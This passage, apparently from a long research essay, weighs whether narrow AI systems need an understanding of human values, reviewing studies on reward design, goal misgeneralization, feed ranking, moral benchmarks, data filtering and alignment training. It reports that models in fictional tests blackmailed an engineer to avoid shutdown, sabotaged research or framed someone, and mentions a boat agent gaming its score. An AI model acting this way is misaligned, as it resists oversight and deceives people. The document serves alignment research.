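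A system's ignorance of human values is also fairly safe in these cases because the system only returns a move, a proof or a shape. A theorem prover that could rent computers and hire people to speed up its work would affect many lives, and checking its proofs in Lean would not reveal those effects.

### A wrong score and a misleading set of examples

Even a toy task can go wrong if its score doesn't match its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

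The agent had no idea what a race is, but the people who chose the score did, and they had assumed that points would reflect progress. DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a faulty shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, designers give each position a number Φ, such as the metres of the course completed, and reward only the change:

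reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat that advances 50 metres gains 50 points, then loses them if it circles back. Every full circle earns zero, so the boat can raise its score only by getting closer to the finish. This better specification fixes the problem, and the AI steering the boat needs no knowledge of people.

OpenAI suggested other fixes, including demonstrations by human players and a little human feedback. It also suggested training on many similar games, from which a system might infer a "common sense" reward. This suggestion is the closest to what critics of a knowledge cap have in mind. But OpenAI pointed out that an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries little penalty might learn that leaving the road never matters much.

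By contrast, the score rewarded the intended goal in the experiment where an agent ignored a coin that researchers had moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which used a game called CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, it started at the left of each level and the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points.

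The success rate alone can hide the mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to solve the problem, an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but most of those coins were just in its path. A program that cycled randomly through three rightward moves got the coin in 55.5% of levels.

A little more variety in the training examples fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level. A maze task required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

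One of their mazes does seem to need some understanding of values. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on why the designers wanted yellow lines, which the training examples didn't show. A system that knew the reason could have worked out which to choose, but the designers could also have settled it with a few more examples.

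The transit planner could have the same problem. If all its training cities have their hospitals in the centre, it may learn to serve the centre rather than the hospitals. Adding a few cities with a different layout to the training data would correct this, if somebody notices the pattern before the planner is used in a city with a hospital on the outskirts.

### Ranking what people read

Ranking social media posts is a very narrow task, since the system only orders a list, but billions of people read the results. Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for two minutes.

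*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what this algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the ten tweets that the algorithm ranked highest for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

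On the whole, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users felt worse about that side after reading them. These effects are mostly modest, but they recur every time somebody opens the site.

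The fault was in the objective. People react to tweets they would rather not see, so better predictions of engagement wouldn't have helped. Milli and colleagues tried a different objective on the tweets they had collected, scoring each 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted more like it and keeping the best ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

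A system that gave people exactly what they asked for would therefore have reduced the abuse aimed at them, but not the abuse aimed at their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply and the feeds did not become more one-sided. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get quite different results.

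Users' ratings can also mislead. In an experiment in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, engagement-based ranking left people with less accurate and more polarized beliefs than any other method tested, but people rated those feeds as more insightful.

Defenders of a knowledge cap can draw some support from a newer experiment, which suggests that a little knowledge of people can be worse than none if a system uses it for the wrong objective. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. An engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80%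 after it, compared with a feed that put the newest posts first. Sorting by time requires no knowledge of people, yet it did better on this measure than a system that had learned what people react to.

The third feed did better still in some respects. It reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Users saw less toxic content than with the engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Recognizing a constructive post takes understanding, unlike counting how often someone posts.

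### Lending a narrow system some judgement

Developers can also leave a narrow system as it is and attach a language model that recognizes harm. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of this in 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. The games often reward bad behaviour, and when experts played for the highest score, 17% of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' standards. The researchers used the games' source code to grade each harmful action from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3.

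The agent in these games chooses actions by estimating how many points each will eventually bring. Hendrycks and colleagues added a language model that they had trained on everyday moral judgements. It reads a possible action as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and scores how wrong it seems. If the score passes a threshold, the software lowers the agent's estimate:

adjusted value = estimated value − 10

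The deduction is large enough to rule the action out in practice. With this artificial conscience, the average harm in a session fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the game completed barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. About half of the improvement came from two of the 25 games, and harm rose in three games.

An agent that completes less than 4% of a game is a poor test of how much a conscience reduces performance. Expert players who finished the games did 14.12 points of harm on average, although they took few unnecessary immoral actions. A strict ban on harm might therefore have made many of the games impossible to win.

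The experiment does help to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of how it is used. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the language model with their own grades, in effect perfect knowledge of what counted as harm, harm fell to 0.13. When they used the same grades to subtract half a point from the agent's reward for each immoral action, harm fell only to 1.26, almost ten times as high. Better understanding made a large difference, but so did the way the researchers connected it to the agent's choices. The agent with the artificial conscience still learned only from the game's points, and the conscience overrode its choices.

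Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did something similar for real people's feeds on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They wrote a browser extension that sends each batch of posts to a language model before the user sees them. The model checks political posts for eight warning signs, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices or political violence. A post with at least four counts as hostile, and the extension can move it up or down the feed.

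The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and split them into two experiments, one that reduced hostile posts and one that increased them, each with a control group. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years. The true benefit of reducing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

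The process added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. Its effect on engagement is less clear. An early version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's account of the published study, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on the site and liked fewer posts. Even a small loss of engagement could matter to a company that depends on advertising.

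The researchers, not the language model, decided that hostility was bad. They took the eight warning signs from earlier work on threats to democracy, and the model identified them in posts about as reliably as trained people do. The main fix was to change the objective, but applying it to millions of posts required software that understood them. A list of banned words wouldn't catch a polite argument for ignoring an election result.

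The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello cautioned in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time. A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some effect lasts. It tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 participants. On average, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

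Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change people's phone feeds, and Stray and colleagues think the effects would be larger if a platform made the changes itself.

Two of the five methods reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount when analyzed separately. One reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations by using language-model classifiers to promote posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and to demote insults and outrage. The other reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations by adding stories from 95 news outlets that outside experts rated as credible and that covered a range of political views. People made most of the judgements in the second method when they drew up the list of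 outlets, and the software only had to match stories to each user's interests.

A third method came closest to Drexler's idea of an approval model. A language model picked political posts it predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. The effect was in the right direction but not statistically significant. The differences between the methods are too small to show that a good list works better than a good prediction, but a list did at least as well in this case.

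### A test for tasks

A narrow system's lack of understanding of people is more likely to cause problems when its task has far-reaching effects on their lives, or when checking its success requires human judgement.

It is easy to answer the second question too generously, because the check has to cover everything people would complain about if the task went badly. For example, a computer can count clicks on a feed without asking anybody, but a feed with many clicks may still be bad.

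| Task | Who suffers from a bad result | What a check without human judgement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Hardly anyone | Everything, through the rules |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Few people until somebody uses it | Nearly everything, through laboratory measurements |
| Steering a simulated racing boat | Nobody | Everything, once the score follows progress |
| Assigning drivers to a fixed bus timetable | Drivers and passengers | Most things, such as legal working hours and uncovered trips |
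| Choosing which bus stops to close | Passengers, a few of them severely | Journey times, but not hardship |
| Ranking a social media feed | Potentially billions of people | Clicks and viewing time, but not whether they did anyone good |

If a system affects few people, a mistake does little harm, and designers can correct the score after seeing what the system does, as they could with the boat. If the check covers everything that matters, the system doesn't need to understand values, even when many people depend on it. A controller that keeps a power grid at the right frequency serves every home in the country, and an instrument can measure whether it succeeds. But if the grid runs short and somebody has to choose which district loses power, frequency readings aren't enough to judge the choice.

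A knowledge cap does the most harm when a task greatly affects people's lives and the available check misses much of what they care about. The missing judgement then has to come from people, through rules or a list, as with the news outlets, or from a second system, as with the language model on X. Another option is to make fewer choices, as a feed does when it puts the newest posts first, but a planner that has to close some stops can't avoid choosing which ones.

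Some parts of a job can also need an understanding of values when other parts don't. Once the council has fixed the routes and the timetable, a system that knows nothing about people could assign the drivers and vehicles, with working hours and rest breaks written in as rules. Deciding whether to close the stop outside the dialysis clinic requires a person or system that knows why patients go there.

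## What smaller models and narrower training data do to value understanding

If a transit planner needs some understanding of people to choose which stops to close, the harm from a knowledge cap depends on how much of that understanding the cap would remove. Most of the relevant studies vary a model's size (its number of parameters) rather than the range of subjects it learned about, so they offer only indirect evidence.

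A small model is usually trained on much the same text as the larger models in its family but has less room to store it, so it retains a little less about every subject. A model under a knowledge cap could be very large and still contain no information about people. A small model's failure to predict people's values therefore doesn't show that breadth matters, and its success doesn't show that a cap would be harmless, because its training data included text about people in either case.

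### What shrinking a model does

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested something close to value understanding in the ordinary sense. They took 144 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, politics and family, and asked language models to estimate what share of people would choose each answer. They then compared the estimates with real answers from 66 countries. Their score depends on how far the estimated answers would have to move, on average, to match the real ones:

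score = 1 − (average number of steps) / (number of possible answers − 1)

Across all the countries, the score generally rose with model size. For China, it rose from 0.72 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.83 for the one with 72 billion. If every question had four possible answers, the smaller model would be off by about 0.84 of a step between answers and the larger one by 0.52. For Germany, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.85, although the model with 3 billion parameters did no better than the smallest.

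The rise in scores is more informative than the scores themselves, because how well a blind guess scores depends on how the real answers are split. If the split is 40, 30, 20 and 10%, guessing 25% for each answer would score 0.83, as high as the largest model's average for China. If 90% of people chose the first answer, 8% the second and 2% the third, the same guess would score only 0.54. A score of 0.72 could therefore reflect a fair amount of knowledge about people or almost none.

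The same study also gives a hint about the breadth of training data. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, about the same gap as between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models on China. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suspect that the training text contains too little from countries like Egypt. But scores for Mongolia were surprisingly high, and even the average of all the countries' answers matches some countries much better than others, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

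*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a much wider range, with 75 model configurations from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. It measures how far the models' moral preferences are from people's. This distance is proportional to size^−0.10, so it is about 21% smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many. Size accounts for only about half of the variation between models. Reasoning before answering also brings models closer to people's preferences, especially small models.

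### Following a moral instruction

Researchers once thought that some moral abilities appeared only above a certain model size. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with between 0.81 billion and 175 billion parameters. A typical question described a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer was that there was no way to tell. Larger models relied more on stereotypes when given only the question, but they also improved more when asked to avoid bias. Asking the largest model to avoid bias and to think the question through first cut its bias score by 84%. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to correct bias on request emerged at 22 billion parameters.

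The request didn't define bias. It worked because the models had already learned the concept, and Herd hopes developers can point a model at a goal in the same way.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, found the same ability below that threshold in Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and careful safety training. On questions about religion and physical appearance, Phi-3 did better than a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters, so training can apparently make up for a large difference in size.

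Liu, Xue and colleagues also varied how explicit the instruction was. When they asked models to avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, the 70-billion-parameter model came close to a perfect score. The smaller models improved too, but they reached a perfect score only when the instruction practically gave them the answer by telling them to use the pronoun "they". Similarly, Design A's operators have to turn "nobody should be stranded" into a rule about distances.

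Moral self-correction may be shallower than its name suggests. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that many models also became more biased when told to be biased, which fits the view that the test partly measures obedience.

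### Moral knowledge and general ability

A developer who limits a model's general abilities might expect its moral knowledge to fall too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for a link between the two. It combines 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, then compares this score with results on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement in everyday situations. The correlation was 0.82, about the same as that between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. More able models tended to do worse on two tests of behaviour, so the link covers moral knowledge but not behaviour.

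ETHICS scores also had a correlation of 0.82 with the computing power used in training. Models trained with more computing power are better at nearly everything, including moral questions, so ETHICS scores would correlate strongly with mathematical ability even if learning mathematics did nothing for moral knowledge. To separate the effect of learning mathematics from the effect of more training overall, Ren and colleagues would have needed some models that were excellent at mathematics but had learned from no fiction, news or conversation. Their results are a good reason not to present higher ETHICS scores as progress on safety, but they can't show how much moral knowledge a model would lose if its breadth were capped.

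### How much understanding there is to lose

High scores on moral tests may also exaggerate what a broad model understands. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. If much of a model's apparent understanding is imitation, limiting its generality would sacrifice less real understanding than the scores suggest.

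Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for stable commitments in five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok. They described two wrongs of different kinds, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. If a model weighs wrongs against each other, its choices should be transitive, so a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C. A planner that fails this test might rate closing the clinic stop as worse than closing the shelter stop, the shelter stop as worse than the school stop, and the school stop as worse than the clinic stop. The council couldn't use those judgements to decide which stop to keep.

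Wasson and colleagues gave each model 12 sets of choices, 60 in all. In 36 sets, the model's choices fit a single ranking. Only 8 sets still passed when the researchers required the model to give at least 90% probability to the answer that matched the ranking. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst wrong to nearly the mildest.

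These problems disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's answers. Four of the five models then had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, as most people would rank them. An average score can therefore make a model's judgement look much steadier than it is in individual cases.

Some of these results are less damning than they sound. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and people also change their moral choices when the order of the options changes. GPT-5.2 passed the stricter test in 6 of its 12 sets, while no other model passed in more than 1. Wasson and colleagues asked for the models' own verdicts, and a model could give inconsistent verdicts but still predict accurately what residents will say about a closure.

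A model's explanations are an even worse guide to its understanding of values than its verdicts are. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that models explain their moral choices in the style of the highest stages of moral development, with remarkably little variation between small and large models, while most human adults reason at a lower stage. The paper suggests that models pick up the style from alignment training, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". How wise a model sounds would therefore reveal little about what a cap had removed.

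### When different kinds of good run together

A model can also understand moral value well but apply it where it doesn't belong. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" and 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water. People's grammar ratings showed no such effect of moral value.

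The researchers also mentioned an object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist while the speaker donates a kidney, and asked for the object's price. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with how moral the deed was and at no more than 0.30 with the real price, though its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's. So a fairly small model can judge stark moral cases almost exactly as people do, and its moral knowledge can distort its judgement of other things.

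Across the models, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the confusion. Models trained on more text confused morality with grammar less, but this was mainly because of one family, Qwen3, and the amount of text isn't the same as its breadth. Cho and colleagues suspect the cause is ordinary language, which uses "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains. Large closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't show the confusion, though some smaller commercial models did.

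This gives defenders of a cap a modest argument. Design B might overestimate how many passengers will use the clinic stop because visiting a sick relative is a kind thing to do. Design A has only the boarding counts, so it can't make that mistake. But developers may not need to limit what a model learns to avoid it. When Cho and colleagues reversed the pattern of activity associated with morality inside Qwen2.5 7B while it rated prices, the correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. A developer could suppress moral knowledge this way during one narrow judgement and leave it available for the next.

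### Removing a dangerous subject

Studies that change the training text come closer to testing a cap. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted to build models that anyone could download but nobody could easily use to make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they first removed text about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

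The filter worked. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in the models' other abilities, which they measured with questions on 53 subjects outside biology, including law, history and philosophy, and with tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. Filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. This supports the idea that a traffic model is harder to repurpose than a general model that developers have merely restricted. The test was limited, though, because 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough suitable text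 could train for longer.

The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. Operators of a capped planner would therefore have to watch what they give it as well as what it learned in training. The same result should partly reassure critics of caps, since the council could attach a note explaining what happens to a patient who misses dialysis. But the filtered biology models could follow the passages because they still had ordinary language and general knowledge. A planner that had never learned from text about people might not understand the note.

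The experiment shows that developers can remove some knowledge cleanly, at least from a model of this size. Hazardous biology suits the method because it consists of precise facts from a small share of documents. Knowledge of people is spread through almost everything people write, including novels and court reports, but also a recipe that suggests making extra for guests or a timetable with more buses on Saturday nights. Removing 8% of the documents would leave most of this knowledge in place. To build a STEM AI, which would learn only about science and mathematics, developers would have to filter out most ordinary text, and the loss of other abilities could be severe.

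### Removing examples of bad conduct

Developers might try a milder cap that removes only the worst of the text about people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this can backfire. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and used an automated tool to score its output from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

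| Method for reducing toxicity | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asking the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means pushing the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. Without any correction, the model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than the clean one. With each of the five methods it was less toxic, though fine-tuning on example answers made little difference. Weak steering worked better on the 4chan model than strong steering did on the clean one, and it did almost no damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text, while strong steering did considerably more. On a second set of prompts, all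 five methods again left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one, but the advantage from steering was much smaller, and weak steering on the 4chan model no longer beat strong steering on the clean one.

Li and colleagues explain this with a much smaller network that had to store 12 patterns in a space with only four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in the training data, the network's representation of it overlapped heavily with its representations of the others. More examples reduced the overlap. If a language model's representation of toxicity overlaps with others in this way, steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts. The model trained on 4chan data did represent toxicity more distinctly. Cho and colleagues doubt that limited space causes the confusion they found between kinds of good, because larger models would then show less of it. The two kinds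 of overlap may therefore have different causes.

The benefit peaked when toxic text made up around 10 to 15% of the total, then began to shrink. Because the amount of clean text was held constant, the models with toxic text also trained on more text overall, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra quantity or variety. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a model trained on cleaner data will be easier to control.

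Removing bad examples also did surprisingly little on its own. The clean model had learned from almost no toxic text and still scored 41.4, only about 8 points below the other model. It had still learned enough about language and people to continue an abusive passage in the same vein. A partial cap of this kind could leave a model able to behave badly while making the behaviour harder to correct. A complete cap avoids that problem, since a traffic model that has never learned to write can't produce abusive text.

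To reconcile the two experiments, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They present this as speculation, but it also fits other studies in which models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers.

Understanding the clinic stop involves learning both facts and tendencies. A filter could probably remove the fact that patients need dialysis several times a week without much other damage. A model can learn from almost any story about a journey that people mind being stranded. Caring whether they are stranded is a tendency, which a filter on facts would neither reliably remove nor create.

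### Removing people

None of these experiments removed knowledge of people and then measured alignment. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, so their results can't show whether ignorance of a subject makes a model harder to direct. Li and colleagues measured how easily they could correct a model, but they changed only the amount of abusive text in its training data.

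A direct test would compare models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, but with different shares of it about people. Researchers would have to replace any text they removed with text on other subjects, or they would be testing the effect of less training. They could give every model the same labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable stop closures, and count how many each needed to handle new cases correctly. Testing several levels of filtering would be better than testing one, because the 4chan results show that the effect of removing text can reverse as more is removed.

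The researchers would also have to judge the models by the plans they chose. A model trained without text about people couldn't understand a question about fairness, so a low score on a written test would show only that it didn't understand the questions.

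## Whether value understanding helps good behaviour carry over to new situations

Developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet, so they train it on some and rely on good behaviour carrying over to the rest. An AI transit planner might learn from a hundred labelled examples of stop closures and then face one unlike any of them. Knowing what people value won't make the planner care about it, but it might make caring easier to instil. Training on those examples could strengthen a concept the planner already has, such as not stranding people, and that concept would also apply to the new closure.

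### How a few cases can strengthen a concept

Training makes many small changes to a network, each of which makes the wanted answer in some case a little more likely. A change that helps in only one case gets reinforced by that case alone, while a change that helps in all of them gets reinforced every time. In a very simple model, the planner's inclination to protect passengers in case i is

inclination = g + sᵢ

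where g is the strength of its general concept and sᵢ is a habit that applies only to that case. If everything starts at zero and each case pushes equally on the concept and on its own habit, n cases push the concept up n times as far as any one habit. The concept then supplies n/(n + 1) of the planner's inclination in each case, or 99% after 100 cases. A new closure has no habit attached to it, but it still gets that 99%. A planner without the concept has only its habits, so the new closure gets nothing.

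The same arithmetic applies to any concept that fits the cases, including the rival concept of pleasing whoever labels the plans. If both concepts fit equally well, training strengthens both equally, so they cancel out in a new case where they conflict.

An early experiment varied a learner's concepts while keeping its training the same. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's ratings of how moral 50 short actions were, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and of how similar the actions were to each other. They also collected similarity ratings from various language models. A simple learning program used one model's similarity ratings to guess what feedback on one action implied about the others. It spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions, with people's moral ratings as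 its reward, and then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

Programs with more human-like similarity ratings chose fewer immoral actions while learning and did better on actions they had never tried. The same was true for values such as honesty and fairness, but not for predicting how difficult an action was. When the researchers rewarded long descriptions instead of moral actions, human-like ratings no longer worked best. In simulations, ratings that differed too much from people's were worse than no ratings, because the program applied what it had learned to the wrong actions.

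This supports the idea that a learner with the right concepts needs less moral training. It also suggests that a partial knowledge cap could do more harm than a complete one if it left a planner with a distorted picture of people. But the test was small, with 50 actions and raters from one country, and it used a program that looks up fixed similarities, which is much simpler than a language model that changes its concepts as it learns.

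### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has since tried something similar on its own models. It had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious fix of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

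They then had a model write new responses that also discussed its ethical reasons for behaving well. Fine-tuning on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when each set had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

Training on about 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the AI facing its own dilemmas, even though the advice looked much less like the tests. In the advice conversations, a user faced the dilemma, so the AI itself was never tempted. The advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. A strengthened concept of acting well could explain these results, but a habit of refusing blackmail couldn't, since the advice didn't involve the AI refusing to blackmail anyone.

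However, the quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote for it. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model knew the same things about ethics either way, so most of the improvement depended on what the developers showed it.

Training on documents can also change how later training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on material about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they were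 trained on beforehand. This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because the fine-tuning examples stayed the same while the concepts available to explain them changed.

OpenAI reported a similar result in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). After models were rewarded for good conduct in realistic scenarios, they improved on dozens of tests, including tests on subjects the training hadn't covered.

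Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they don't expect them to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encourages that. Their models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked for their own views, so a model can learn a description of good character without fully applying it to itself.

### Which values spread together

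If training strengthens concepts, its effects should spread most between values that a model represents in similar ways. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using values from Anthropic's constitution. For each of 49 values, they trained a separate copy of each of four base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on that value alone and measured the effect on 66 values.

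Their measure is the share of the remaining gap that the training closes. If a model acts fairly in 60% of test cases, and training it on honesty alone raises this to 70%, the score is

(0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training a model on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. A measure of this kind could have reached at most about 0.89, so much of the variation in these effects remains unexplained.

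The researchers also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. Models were better at returning to their values after a planted bad reply when the values in their set had similar internal patterns (a correlation of 0.43). Coherent sets of values therefore seem more robust, as one would expect if the values reinforce a shared concept.

Training one trait can also change others for the worse. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. If a council trained Design B to be kind to patients, it might also become less likely to deliver bad news. Design A has fewer concepts that such training could disturb.

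### How far the effect of documents reaches

Training on documents about good behaviour can have a large effect in situations similar to those the documents describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic documents about AIs that behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions for an AI assistant.

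| What the model read | Questions like the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing a subject helped, which gives some support to a selective cap. Adding good examples helped much more, even with the bad ones still there. The advantage remained after further training. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

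These were multiple-choice questions, and the results look weaker in more realistic settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes using the same kind of documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

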